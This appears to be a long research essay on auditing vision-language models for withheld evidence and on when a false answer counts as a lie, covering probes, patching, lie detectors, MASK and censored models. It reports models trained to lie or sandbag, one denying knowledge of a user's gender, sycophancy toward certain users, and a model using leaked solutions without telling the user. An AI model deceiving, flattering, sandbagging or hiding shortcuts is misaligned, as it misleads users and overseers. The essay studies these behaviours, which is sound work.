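*Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested models on edited pictures, such as an ostrich with three legs. When the models gave the usual number of legs, probes could often recover the number in the picture. In 49.8% of such errors by Qwen2.5-VL-3B, and 62.5% by the 7B version, a probe at some intermediate layer gave the correct count a probability above 50%. However, a flexible probe can work out an answer that the model never reached.

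These probes were small neural networks. If most edits added one leg, a probe could recognise the animal, detect that the picture was unusual and learn to add one to the usual count. The probe could then give the right count even if the model itself represented only the kind of animal and the fact that the picture was unusual.

Researchers can check for this with a control task, which John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed in a 2019 paper that Nguyen and colleagues cite. They train the same kind of probe on arbitrary labels, such as a random number assigned to each kind of animal. Since the model never computed these labels, the probe can only memorise them. If a probe scores 90% on the real counts and 85% on the arbitrary numbers, the 90% reveals little about the model. A score of 20% on the arbitrary numbers would make the 90% much more convincing.

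A simple probe is also limited in how much it can compute. In *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026), a more flexible probe was at most 2 percentage points more accurate than a linear one, so recovering the information didn't require elaborate processing.

Researchers can also remove the task from the prompt. *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes probes trained to detect whether an object in a picture was the one a request referred to. When the request came before the image, the probes' accuracy rose from chance in the early layers to a peak in the middle or late layers. When the prompt didn't state the task, newly trained probes stayed at chance in every layer, because the picture alone didn't contain the answer.

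In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) asked about the colour, material or shape of an object in an image. They put the image before the question so that the question couldn't affect the image's hidden states. They applied the logit lens to the part of the image that contained the object and checked whether the correct word ranked above its alternatives. They then estimated how often the model answered wrongly even though it had encoded the right evidence.

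An imperfect probe makes this share hard to measure, so they calculated bounds. Let u be the share of errors in which the evidence was present, and n the share in which the probe found nothing. If the probe finds nothing in a share m of the cases where the evidence is truly absent, those cases alone contribute (1 − u)m to n. Therefore n ≥ (1 − u)m, which gives

u ≥ 1 − n/m.

The researchers couldn't observe m directly, so they replaced it with the probe's failure rate on pictures where they had made the evidence harder to see, for example by blurring the object. They assumed the probe would fail at least as often when the evidence was completely absent.

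For LLaVA-1.6-7B, the probe found nothing in 15.6% of errors. The reported lower bound implies a failure rate of about 69% on the degraded pictures:

u ≥ 1 − 0.156/0.693 = 0.775.

If the assumption holds, the evidence was present in at least 77.5% of the errors. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the lower bound was 61%. The assumption could fail if degrading a picture also removed surrounding clues that let the probe guess correctly when the object itself provided no evidence. The bounds also don't show whether the model could have used the evidence. Testing that requires an intervention.

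### Turning a blue banana yellow

In Nooralahzadeh and colleagues' experiment with recoloured objects, the pictured colour won in the final layer for 58% to 96% of the 493 pictures, depending on the model. The researchers wanted to know whether the models had failed to encode the pictured colour in the remaining cases.

The researchers measured how far the hidden states for a recoloured object, such as a blue banana, lay from those for the normal one. The average distance was similar for right and wrong answers, with a ratio between 0.81 and 1.20. The difference was not statistically significant in six of the ten models, and in three of the other four the distance was larger for wrong answers. Distance alone doesn't show that the states hold different information about colour, so the researchers also trained probes to recognise the colour. In the seven models with reported results, the probes'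 average confidence in the pictured colour differed by at most 0.022 between right and wrong answers.

A better predictor was how strongly a model's final layer favoured the pictured colour over the usual one. Across seven models, this correlated at 0.85 with how often the picture won. The correlation is unsurprising because the researchers defined a win by which colour the final layer favoured.

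The causal evidence comes from the patching experiment described earlier. Replacing hidden states with those from a normally coloured object, such as a yellow banana, flipped 60% to 84% of answers to the usual colour. Replacing the states only at the image positions produced 70% to 101% as many changes, depending on the model, while replacing them only at the text positions changed at most 2% of answers. The answers therefore depended on information at the image positions.

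However, the answers that changed had been correct, and the patch replaced evidence for blue with evidence for yellow. When a model wrongly answered "yellow", it already had the hidden states from the blue banana, and they had not produced the right answer. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues emphasise that no answer changed from the usual colour to the pictured one. But a yellow banana's hidden states contain no evidence for blue, so the patch could hardly have had that effect. The experiment shows that image states matter to correct answers, but not whether they could have corrected the wrong ones.

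Zhou and colleagues patched in the opposite direction, but their result doesn't settle this either. In 197 pairs of normal and edited pictures, Qwen2.5-VL-3B counted correctly in 138 of the normal pictures and 6 of the edited ones. The researchers took the hidden state at the last prompt position from the run with each edited picture and put it into the run with the matching normal picture. This had little effect before layers 21 to 23, but the effect jumped at layer 27 and eventually reached an average shift of 0.30 in the log-odds towards the edited count.

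Replacing the state at the final layer replaces everything that determines the next word, so 0.30 is the full effect of editing the picture, which multiplies the odds of the edited count by only 1.35. The patch therefore influenced the answer as weakly as the edited picture did.

The late jump may also explain why Nooralahzadeh and colleagues found almost no effect when they patched only the last position. They patched layers nearer the middle of the models, where the information that determines the answer may not yet have reached that position.

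### Switching off attention heads

Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, used recoloured pictures from the same collection, but asked both what colour the object was in the picture and what colour it usually is. Five models answered the second question correctly 92% to 96% of the time when the picture showed the normal colour, but only 18% to 56% when it showed the wrong one. In these failures, the models gave the colour in the picture and left out their general knowledge.

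This is consistent with the earlier study, in which most models also followed the picture most of the time. It also shows that the information missing from an answer can be a remembered fact rather than something in the image.

Lietzow and colleagues kept the picture fixed and patched hidden states between the two questions, in both directions. They found that 2.5% to 4.8% of the attention heads had a strong effect on which colour the model gave. Then they set the output of those heads to zero at the last position. When the question asked for the usual colour, 68% to 96% of answers changed to the pictured one. When it asked for the pictured colour, only 0.8% to 7.5% changed to the usual one.

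Setting a head's output to zero gives stronger evidence that a model holds unreported information than patching in states from another picture does, because it doesn't add any information about the strawberry being blue. If the model's answer changes from "red" to "blue", the pictured colour must already have been available elsewhere in the model. The original answer was still correct, because the question asked for the usual colour.

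The researchers analysed only pictures for which a model answered both questions correctly, which left between 73 and 212 of the 467 pictures per model. Their results explain how models produce the usual colour when they succeed, but not why they often fail. A second test with odd scenes, such as a snowplough clearing sand, found a similar pattern with 17 to 33 pictures per model.

The claim that models follow vision by default also depends partly on how the researchers chose the heads. In a further check, they found heads by changing the picture while keeping the question fixed. In three of the five models, switching off these heads affected more answers about the pictured colour than about the usual colour (40.6% against 1.4% in Qwen2.5-VL-3B). Lietzow and colleagues point out that this is still below the 68% to 96% in their main experiment, but it shows that answers based on the picture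 can also depend on a small group of heads.

### Conflicts during long reasoning

Models that write out their reasoning may encounter the same conflict many times before they answer. In *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected about 7,500 examples of such reasoning from three models. Each question contained a conflict between the image and the text, the image and the model's general knowledge, or the text and that knowledge. Another language model marked passages that relied on incompatible facts, and found at least one in 78% to 90% of the examples.

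Linear probes could detect these passages from the hidden states. Given one passage with a particular kind of conflict and one without it, the probes scored the first higher about 93% to 99% of the time. But the labels came from the models' own text, so these conflicts already appeared in the output. The result is therefore weaker evidence than Nguyen and colleagues' probes that models hold information missing from their answers.

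The probes may also have used differences between the sets of questions. In one model, the reasoning averaged 239 tokens (words or parts of words) when the text conflicted with general knowledge, and 1,769 when it conflicted with the image. A probe might distinguish these kinds of conflict by the style or subject of the reasoning.

Tang and colleagues tried three ways of changing the models' behaviour. The first favoured words that were more likely with a clear image than with a distorted one. The second added a fixed direction to the hidden states. The third used the probe to choose continuations that seemed less likely to involve a conflict. The third method reduced obvious errors by about 30% when the aim was to follow the source that the benchmark treated as reliable.

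Interventions meant to make models follow the source they favoured less mostly failed or made the answers worse. Tang and colleagues suggest that models have an internal preference for sources they treat as reliable, and that this preference is easier to reinforce than to reverse. A failed intervention therefore doesn't show that a model lacks the information in the disfavoured source. Results varied even when the interventions pushed models towards the source they already favoured. In one model, the method based on distorted images raised the measured conflict rate from 3% to 15% when the image and text disagreed.

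### Correcting answers without supplying the evidence

To show that evidence already inside a model is enough to correct its answer, researchers need to start with wrong answers and intervene without supplying that evidence. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues came close to this with steering, in which they calculated the average difference between the hidden states for recoloured and normal pictures, then added it at every position while the model processed a new picture. They also tried a more selective version that adjusted individual features of the hidden states. The table shows results from the better method for each of three models, tested on 293 pictures. The number of initial errors is calculated from the reported accuracy.

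| Model | Errors before steering | Errors corrected | New errors | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 41 | 6 | 0 | +2.0 points |
| InternVL2 | 48 | 14 | 3 | +3.8 points |
| Qwen2-VL | 34 | 11 | 1 | +3.4 points |

Steering corrected 31 of the 123 errors, or about a quarter. These figures come from the best of five layers in each model, so they may slightly overstate how well steering works.

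The corrections are still informative. In the simpler version, the researchers added the same difference whatever colour the object had. That difference contained no information about whether a given banana was blue or green, so the specific colour had to come from the model's own hidden states. Hua and colleagues' finding that strengthening a single attention head improved reports about many different images supports the same inference.

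Veikherman and colleagues increased a model's attention to the part of the image that contained the object. This corrected errors twice as often when a probe had detected the relevant evidence as when it had not. The intervention indicated the object's location, but not its colour or shape. The result suggests that the probe was detecting something the model could use, at least in some of its failures.

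The remaining errors are harder to interpret, because the interventions may have been too crude to make use of the evidence, or the evidence may have been in a form that the later layers couldn't use. The high share of errors with decodable evidence therefore doesn't show how many errors a model could have avoided.

Numerical answers would allow a stricter test. Suppose a model answers 0.60 whenever the sentence gives that value, wherever the marker is on the ruler. A researcher could strengthen the model's attention to the image by the same amount on every trial. If the model then answers 0.50 when the marker is at 0.50 and 0.30 when it is at 0.30, the marker's position must have come from the image and not from the intervention. If the model answers 0.50 in both cases, the intervention has only lowered its answers.

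## When unused evidence amounts to dishonesty

Suppose an audit shows that a model held the marker's position, 0.50, when it answered 0.60. Whether the answer was dishonest depends on why the model left that evidence out. There are at least five possible reasons, and each needs a different check.

### Five reasons for leaving evidence out

The model may have failed to choose the right source when its sources conflicted. When Hua and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-VL what an image showed, for example, it often named the object in the caption instead. An auditor can identify this failure by removing the competing source, or strengthening the model's use of the right one, and checking whether the answer becomes correct. The error should also be equally common no matter who asks or what answer they hope for.

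The model may be justified in deferring to the sentence, as when the image is badly blurred and the sentence is precise. If that is why it defers, it will rely more on the image when the auditor makes the sentence less reliable.

An instruction may set a frame for the answer, such as a story in which London is the capital of France. The auditor can ask for the real capital outside the story and expect the answer "Paris". The auditor also has to check that the answer's readers know about the frame. If a company tells a model to write a review as a satisfied customer, the review's readers don't know, as the company does, that the customer is invented.

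A model may depart from its evidence because it has learned to agree with the user. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained models to praise work uncritically when the user seemed to be a researcher at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and to give everyone else balanced feedback. An auditor can detect this by changing the user and keeping the work the same. The models also denied the habit when asked, which looks more like an attempt to mislead. One model can therefore depart from its evidence for more than one reason.

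Another of their models, which they trained to believe that the user was female, made a clearer attempt to mislead. When it translated "I went to the bakery" into French for the user, it chose the feminine form, "je suis allée". When the user asked whether it believed they were male or female, it wrote in its reasoning that it knew and should deny knowing, then answered that it had no information about the user's gender. Few models will spell out a plan like this, and when a model doesn't, the auditor has to find out whether its false answer depends on what the reader will come to believe.

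### From holding p to lying about it

The accusation usually starts from the observation that a model holds some fact, p, and says not-p. Several more premises are needed to conclude that it lies:

1. The model holds p, meaning that the information is recoverable and affects its behaviour.
2. The model believes p, meaning that it treats p as true after weighing everything else it has.
3. It still believes p when it gives the answer.
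4. The answer asserts not-p, and is not a quotation, a joke or a line in a story.
5. The model asserts not-p so that someone will believe it.

The experiments on hidden states showed that a successful probe isn't enough to establish that a model holds p, and establishing that it believes p takes still more evidence. A model that reads 0.50 from the image and 0.60 from the sentence may hold both readings and have a best estimate of 0.58. If it answers 0.58, it is reporting what it believes, even though the answer contradicts the image.

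### When a probe and an answer disagree

*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) is an early and influential test of whether models believe the information they hold. Other researchers had found that probes trained on a model's hidden states judged facts slightly more accurately than the model's own answers did, and some concluded that models "lie". The paper compares probes with answers on three sets of questions, using the small models GPT2-XL and GPT-J. In its example, a model asked whether the singer Sting is a police officer gives "yes" a probability of 0.70, while the probe gives that answer only a 0.1 chance of being correct.

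They sorted such disagreements by how confident each side was:

- In confabulation, the model is confidently wrong and the probe is unsure.
- In "deception", the model is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right.
- In heterogeneity, the model and the probe are each better on different questions.

Only the case that *Cognitive Dissonance* calls deception resembles a model holding one answer internally and giving another, and it was rare on two of the three question sets. It was more common on the third, a set of true and false claims called CREAK, but the probe also made more errors there. The probe's advantage came largely from better calibration, meaning that its confidence more closely matched how often it was right. Casper pointed out in a talk on the paper that the comparison was also uneven, because the probe had trained on many examples of the task and the model had seen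 none. When the researchers trained GPT2-XL on the same kind of questions, its answers beat the probe by 6.9 and 4.0 percentage points on two sets and lost by 1.7 on the other.

On science questions, GPT-J's answers were 84.1% accurate and the probe's were 88.6%, but a weighted average of their probabilities was 90.5% accurate. If the probe had only been reading a truth that the model concealed, including the model's own answers should not have improved accuracy.

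Liu and colleagues say they use "deception" only to match earlier work and claim nothing about intentions. Nobody had given the models they tested a reason to mislead, so their results show how easily disagreement arises without dishonesty, but not how often a model under pressure will contradict itself. Later work added that pressure and looked for stronger evidence of belief.

### Checking that a liar believes otherwise

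Researchers often study lying by training a model to do it, but this training does not guarantee that premises 2 and 3 hold. A model trained to claim that the sky is green might come to believe it, or might produce the sentence as a reflex, without internally representing the claim as false. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of open models that researchers had trained to deceive or conceal, and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

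They therefore trained 13 models of their own, based on two versions of Qwen that write out their reasoning, and kept only the responses in which the reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief. Training had included examples of such reasoning, so the models could still have been imitating it. For this reason, they also tested some of the models on unfamiliar tasks where the belief would matter without anyone asking about it, such as the French translation. Models trained to assume a particular gender acted on that belief in 60% of cases for the older Qwen and 78% for the newer one. Models trained to underperform at mathematics in English reasoned about doing so on 94% of new problems.

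This is good evidence of belief. But to prove that a model believes p while denying it, the researchers need a method that reveals the belief, and such a method is itself a lie detector. A test set built this way therefore leaves out any lie that no existing method can reveal.

Cooney and colleagues also require the model to hold the belief in the same context where it lies. A right answer elsewhere is weaker evidence, because a model can treat a claim as true in one conversation and false in another.

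### Changing the incentive and nothing else

The cue-combination experiments described so far change the evidence and measure the effect on the answer. They give the observer no reason to misreport what they perceived, so any departure from the ideal points to the senses, the weights or the decision rule. A test of honesty also requires holding the evidence fixed and changing only what the observer gains by reporting it. If the answer changes but the belief does not, the incentive has affected the report.

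Many ways of applying pressure also supply evidence. Suppose a picture shows either a dog or a cat, and a model is 70% sure it is a dog (odds of 7 to 3). The user then says, "It's a cat." If users are right 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated to the model's, this claim divides the odds of a dog by four, to 7 to 12, or a probability of about 37%. A model that now answers "cat" has both agreed with the user and reported its own best estimate.

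Suppose the user instead says, "I'd love it to be a cat." If people are equally likely to say this whichever animal is in the picture, the statement doesn't change the odds. The model should still be 70% sure of a dog, and if it switches to "cat", the evidence can't explain the change.

Real preferences usually carry some information about the truth. A student who hopes the answer is 0.60, for example, has probably worked it out as 0.60. The experimenter can remove this information by tossing a coin to decide which answer earns the user a bonus, and telling the model about the coin toss. The user's preference is then independent of the truth, and the model has the information needed to infer this.

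Even a pure incentive can change what a model believes as well as what it reports. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 includes a measure of motivated reasoning, in which a model skews its reading of the evidence towards a conclusion it has a stake in. A model that did this with the ruler would misread the marker and then faithfully report what it believed. To distinguish this from a false report, the auditor has to measure the model's belief again while the incentive is in place.

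A change in the answer also doesn't prove that the model believed otherwise. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes an experiment from Liars' Bench, a collection of lies and honest answers by four open models. Researchers trained the models to answer true-or-false questions wrongly whenever the prompt began with a certain kind of phrase, such as a male first name or a formal greeting. A greeting carries no information about the right answer, so the evidence stays the same. But the models may simply have learned to reverse their answers after a greeting, so Cooney and colleagues do not count the changed answers as proof of lying.

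The model may also perceive an incentive that the experimenter never intended. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), 43% of transcripts in Anthropic's audit of the later Claude Mythos 5.2 contained internal signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a concrete choice. As cheema complains, Anthropic gave little indication of whether this made the model behave better or worse. A model that expects its honesty to be graded has a reason to report the dog regardless of what the user would love to hear.

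### Beliefs without pressure, answers under it

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) introduced the best-known benchmark of this kind, built from 1,500 scenarios written by people. In each, one prompt gives the model a reason to say something false, for example in a press statement. In separate prompts, the model answers neutral questions about the same fact three times. For yes-or-no facts, it also answers two related questions, as a check that its answers are consistent. A statement made under pressure counts as a lie if it contradicts a belief the model holds consistently. Whether the belief is true doesn't matter, so a model that is honestly mistaken passes.

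To separate pressure from evidence, Ren and colleagues excluded prompts that might reasonably change a model's belief, such as those claiming that new evidence supported the false answer. They also excluded matters of opinion and obviously silly requests.

In the early 2025 results, the ten models with listed rates lied in between 27% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 63% (Grok 2) of scenarios. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest (−0.60). A later study using the same framework, summarised in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), found that about 83% of models yielded to pressure and that larger, more capable models were again not reliably more honest.

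Some models now do much better. On Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which uses 500 private scenarios, honesty scores range from about 42% to 96%. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, three Claude models from 2026 scored 89.1% (Sonnet 4.6), 90.3% (Opus 4.6) and 95.4% (Mythos Preview), presumably on MASK's public scenarios.

A score of 95% means that the model did not lie in 95% of scenarios. That share includes scenarios in which the model evaded the question or had no stable belief, which Scale Labs puts at roughly 25% to 35% for most models. A model could therefore score 95% while telling the truth in only 65% of scenarios, evading in 30% and lying in 5%. Automatic grading adds uncertainty, since the original pipeline agreed with human labels on 86.4% of a sample. Errors of that size hardly affect a comparison between 27% and 63%, but they could obscure the difference between two models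 that each lie about 5% of the time.

Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, scored lower than the other Claude models released since Mythos Preview. Anthropic traced the drop to cases in which operators used the system prompt, their standing instructions to the model, to request false claims, such as that the moon landing was faked. The model identified the claim as false in its reasoning but complied, partly because it judged the response to be "low-harm".

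These cases give direct evidence that the model believed p while writing not-p, which Liu and colleagues' probes could not provide. The last two premises are doubtful. A user who asked for a conspiracy theory knows what they are getting, but a user who doesn't know about the system prompt may take the claim at face value. MASK can't settle which description fits, because Ren and colleagues wrote the intention to mislead into their scenarios and did not test whether the models had it.

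### Models trained to censor

MASK applies pressure through a prompt that researchers wrote. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, looked for falsehoods that arose without researchers' help. Chinese developers train their models to censor subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs. The models often refuse to discuss these subjects or make false claims about them, but sometimes answer correctly.

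The researchers generated 960 questions on 12 such subjects and collected five answers to each from Qwen3-32B. They took the 100 questions with the least accurate answers, used ten to tune their methods and kept 90 for the test. To establish the truth, they collected 20 answers to each question from GPT-4.1-mini, which does not censor these subjects, and kept the more than 1,500 facts that appeared at least three times and that another model confirmed. They then counted how many of these facts the censored models stated or contradicted.

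Three methods brought out the truth most reliably. One removed the usual chat format and had the model continue a document that contrasted a censored AI's answer with an unbiased one. Another put 16 truthful answers on unrelated subjects before the question. The third trained the model further on examples of honesty that had nothing to do with China. With ten attempts at each question, this honesty training raised the share of facts revealed by Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, the smaller of the two main models, from 26% to 73%.

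None of the methods used material about the censored subjects, so the additional facts must have come from the models. But the methods may work without making a model more honest. Training on ordinary chat data also helped, as did filling the prompt with random questions and answers, and Casademunt and colleagues suggest that some of the best methods impair the model's ability to hide information. The two methods that needed no access to a model's internals also worked on three much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1, though no method removed every falsehood.

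The detection results are more telling because they show that the same model could make a false claim and recognise it as false. When the researchers presented a censored model's answer to it as another model's work and asked it to judge the answer, its verdicts were nearly as accurate as those of GPT-4.1-mini. Asking for a confession worked less well, because Qwen3-32B confessed to falsehoods but also to some truthful answers, and the smaller model confessed more often after truthful answers than after false ones. Linear probes trained on unrelated statements did about as well as the verdicts in the smaller model and somewhat worse in the larger one.

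These results are strong evidence that the models hold the facts, and good evidence that they believe them in at least some contexts. It is less clear what a model believes while giving a censored answer. The study also has no version of the same model without the censorship training, so it can't show how each answer would have read otherwise. And the study favoured questions that a model sometimes answers truthfully, so the results may not hold for subjects that a model never discusses.

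### Lie detectors that reverse

A reliable lie detector would fill this gap by showing what a model believed as it answered. Current detectors work well on lies that resemble their training examples and much less well on others. Cooney and colleagues tested three detectors that use a model's hidden states or output probabilities, first on models prompted to lie and then on the models they had trained to lie. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the detector's success rates on lies and on honest answers, and AUROC, which is the probability that the detector scores a random lie higher than a random honest answer. Guessing gives 0.5 on both.

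| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the answer itself | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier using replies to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The probe on the answer still ranked trained lies above honest answers about three quarters of the time, but its verdicts were almost useless. Part of the failure therefore came from the cut-off between "honest" and "lying", which the researchers had set using ordinary conversations. Another language model that read the written reasoning did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. But the researchers had selected lies that the reasoning revealed, so this result overstates how well the method works.

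Some probes do worse than chance. In July 2026, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, entered a competition to detect lies by open models, and later published a retrospective. EleutherAI tested five of its linear probes on a range of deception datasets. Each probe did very well on some datasets, but gave significantly higher lie scores to honest answers than to lies on at least one other. On the same questions, one of the competition's baseline methods scored 0.85 for Qwen and 0.34 for Gemma, another open model. For Gemma, the method gave the honest answer a higher lie score than the lie in about two out of three comparisons.

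EleutherAI's explanation is that the probes find real signals whose meaning changes with the context. For example, a probe that has learned to detect when a false claim is under discussion will catch lies in a quiz where honest answers contain only true statements. But in a conversation where honest answers correct the user's mistakes, it will flag the corrections as lies. *Telling FIBS* is more encouraging, reporting that probes can catch deception that models don't put into words. Both findings can hold if auditors have to validate a probe on the kind of case where they will use it.

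A detector can also succeed without learning anything about the suspect model's beliefs. EleutherAI chose 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B answered correctly five times out of five and 60 that it always got wrong, and paired every question with the same reply, a claim not to know the answer. The reply was false for the first group and true for the second. Three other language models could still tell the groups apart, with an AUROC between 0.66 and 0.76. They seem to have done so by judging whether they knew the answer themselves, which would work because models learn from much the same text. This approach would fail on the ruler, because the experimenter chooses each position at random and outside knowledge can't reveal what the model saw.

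### Whether a lie requires intent

The competition followed Liars' Bench in counting any statement a model believes to be false as a lie. EleutherAI objects that the traditional philosophical definition also requires the speaker to intend the listener to believe the statement. Without that condition, sarcasm about the weather would be a lie. So would an answer in Liars' Bench that places Ankara in Luxembourg, although it misleads nobody who reads all of it. The answer first explains that the city is in Turkey and announces that it will give a deceptive answer for the sake of the exercise. Liu and colleagues make the related point that human deception involves a picture of what other people think, and they doubted that the models of 2023 had one.

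There are good reasons to leave intent out of the definition. Intent is even harder to establish than belief, and someone who acts on a false answer suffers the same harm whether or not the model meant to deceive them. Cooney and colleagues adopt the broader definition, and note that for some purposes even belief is unnecessary, because a detector that picks up general misbehaviour can still help prevent harm. Censorship is an awkward case for the traditional definition because the intention to keep readers from the truth may belong entirely to the developers. A test that looks for that intention only in the model could fail to flag a system that misleads people every day.

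The two sides are partly answering different questions. A reader deciding whether to rely on an answer needs to know only whether the model has, without saying so, reported something other than what it believes. Calling the model a liar makes a claim about its aims and therefore requires evidence of intent. That claim will affect how people expect the model to behave in new situations.

An auditor could in principle obtain such evidence with the ruler test by offering the model a reward if the reader believes an answer of 0.60, then telling it on some trials that the reader has already seen the marker at 0.50. A model that has learned to answer 0.60 by reflex should still do so on those trials, but a model that aims to create a false belief has no reason to, because the attempt is bound to fail. If the false answers mostly disappear on those trials, the model was taking account of what the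 reader would believe. A model that was avoiding being caught would show the same pattern, but it too would be taking account of what the reader knows.

### When the model says nothing false

A model can mislead by omission, without asserting anything it believes to be false. MASK deliberately excludes such omissions, and EleutherAI counts them among the forms of deception that current benchmarks miss. Anthropic tested one kind by giving models programming tasks in which the solution had been left in the files. Claude Mythos 5.1 used a leaked solution without telling the user 70.1% of the time. Its final message could mislead the user without containing a false sentence, because the user would naturally assume that the model had solved the problem itself.

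Anthropic also used a tool that translates a model's internal states into English descriptions. In some transcripts, the model left out a caveat that it appeared to regard as important. Most of the transcripts came from an early version of the model, and Anthropic examined them because its monitoring had flagged them, so they don't show how common such omissions are.

Whether an omission is dishonest depends on what the user could reasonably expect to be told. A user who asks only for the best estimate of the marker's position has no grounds for complaint if a model answers 0.58 without mentioning that the image and the sentence disagree. If the user asked the model to report any disagreement, and the model noticed one, the same answer withholds what the user asked for.

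## A cue-conflict audit worked through with numbers

An auditor could combine the tests described so far into one procedure to find where a piece of evidence stopped affecting a model's answer. The audit below is hypothetical, and its figures are round numbers invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

The auditor gives the model a photograph of a green crate with the number 17 on its side and a delivery note that says crate 17 is red, then asks what colour the crate is. The prompt states that both sources describe the same crate on the same day, so the model has little reason to discard one as irrelevant. The crate is fictional, so the model can't have learned its colour in training. For the same reason, Schuster and colleagues removed from their invented facts any proper name that had an English Wikipedia article.

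The audit uses many such crates, half of them with the colours swapped. The figures below are averages over the crates that are green in the photograph and red in the note.

### Measuring the prior and each source alone

The auditor first asks the question with no source, with the note alone and with the photograph alone, and records the log-odds of "red" against "green" each time. The log-odds with no source are the prior, and the auditor subtracts them from the other two values to get the evidence from each source.

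| What the model sees | Log-odds of red | Probability of red | Evidence for red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only (the prior) | 0.2 | 55% | – |
| Note and question | 2.2 | 90% | 2.0 |
| Photograph and question | −2.8 | 6% | −3.0 |

If the model added these up, its log-odds of answering "red" with both sources present would be 0.2 + 2.0 − 3.0 = −0.8, which is a 31% chance.

The log-odds can be misleading if the model capitalises its answers differently from the words being scored. Barua and colleagues found that Gemma3 would produce "No" while giving almost zero probability to "no", the form they were scoring. When they started the model's reply with "The answer is", the median combined probability of the two answers they were comparing rose from about 3 in 100 million to 0.6. An auditor should therefore check that "red" and "green" together account for a good share of the probability.

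The auditor also has to decide what to do with crates whose colour the model can't read. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) deals with a similar problem by asking each model every question five times without the conflicting passage, and keeping only the questions on which the models show they know the answer. This kind of filter suits an audit of withheld evidence, but some crates will pass by luck, which makes the image evidence look stronger than it is. The auditor can avoid this by measuring the evidence again on the crates that pass.

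### Fitting the weights without an incentive

Next, the model sees both sources, and nothing in the prompt favours either colour. Suppose its log-odds average 0.2, a 55% chance of "red". A weight of 1.2 on the note and 0.8 on the photograph would explain this:

1.2 × 2.0 − 0.8 × 3.0 + 0.2 = 0.2.

Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 would also give 0.2, because the two contributions still cancel. A model that ignored both sources would give 0.2 as well, since that is the prior. To find the weights, the auditor has to vary the reliability of each source, for example by replacing words in the note and blurring the photograph, and measure the evidence again at each level.

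| Condition | Text evidence | Image evidence | Unweighted sum | With weights of 1.2 and 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both intact | 2.0 | −3.0 | −0.8 (31%) | 0.2 (55%) |
| Note garbled | 1.0 | −3.0 | −1.8 (14%) | −1.0 (27%) |
| Photograph blurred | 2.0 | −1.5 | 0.7 (67%) | 1.4 (80%) |
| Both degraded | 0.5 | −1.5 | −0.8 (31%) | −0.4 (40%) |

Suppose the model's answers match the last column in the first three conditions. Garbling the note reduces the text evidence by 1.0 and the answer by 1.2, so the text weight is 1.2. Blurring the photograph weakens the image evidence by 1.5 and raises the answer by 1.2, so the image weight is 0.8. The auditor leaves the fourth condition out of the fit and uses it to test whether the weights predict the answer to a new combination of evidence. They do if the model's answer is close to −0.4.

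A real audit would use more levels. It would also estimate its uncertainty by refitting the weights to random resamples of whole crates, because different versions of one crate aren't independent. Barua and colleagues likewise resampled whole examples. Their text weights, fitted to individual examples, ran from 0.43 to 0.86, so the text weight of 1.2 here is high. But the ratio of 1.5 between the two weights is close to their most text-favouring result.

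It also helps to choose questions with a small prior. The formula counts the prior in full, but in Qwen3.5-4B, one of Barua and colleagues' four main models, the prior had only 53% to 66% of the expected effect. With a prior of 0.2, this error changes the prediction by less than 0.1.

### Adding a preference that carries no evidence

The auditor now adds a sentence saying that the user will earn a bonus if the model answers "red", as decided by a coin toss. The toss is random, so the evidence stays the same. Suppose the log-odds of "red" rise to 1.5, an 82% chance. They were 0.2 without the incentive, so the effect to explain is 1.5 − 0.2 = 1.3.

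Using the unweighted sum of −0.8 as the baseline would overstate the excess by 1.0, putting it at 2.3, because the model was already biased towards the note before anyone mentioned a bonus.

An excess of 1.3 is the shift that would be justified if a source with a 79% chance of being right had called the crate red. The model may have treated the user's wish as evidence, despite the coin toss. The word "red" in the added sentence may also make "red" a more likely answer. To test for this, the auditor can add a sentence that mentions a red bonus card but gives the user no stake in the answer. In another version, the bonus goes to "green", and the log-odds should fall below 0.2.

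Repeating the experiment with degraded sources shows how the wish affects the log-odds. The wish could add a constant 1.3, raise the weight on the note from 1.2 to 1.85, or cut the weight on the photograph from 0.8 to about 0.37. All three changes give log-odds of 1.5 when both sources are intact, but their results differ when one is degraded.

| Condition, with the bonus on "red" | Constant shift | Higher weight on the note | Lower weight on the photograph |
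|---|---|---|---|
| Both intact | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Note garbled | 0.3 | −0.35 | 0.3 |
| Photograph blurred | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.05 |

A constant shift suggests the wish affects the answer separately from the two sources. A change in weight suggests the model treats one source differently because of the wish, which could be a form of motivated reasoning.

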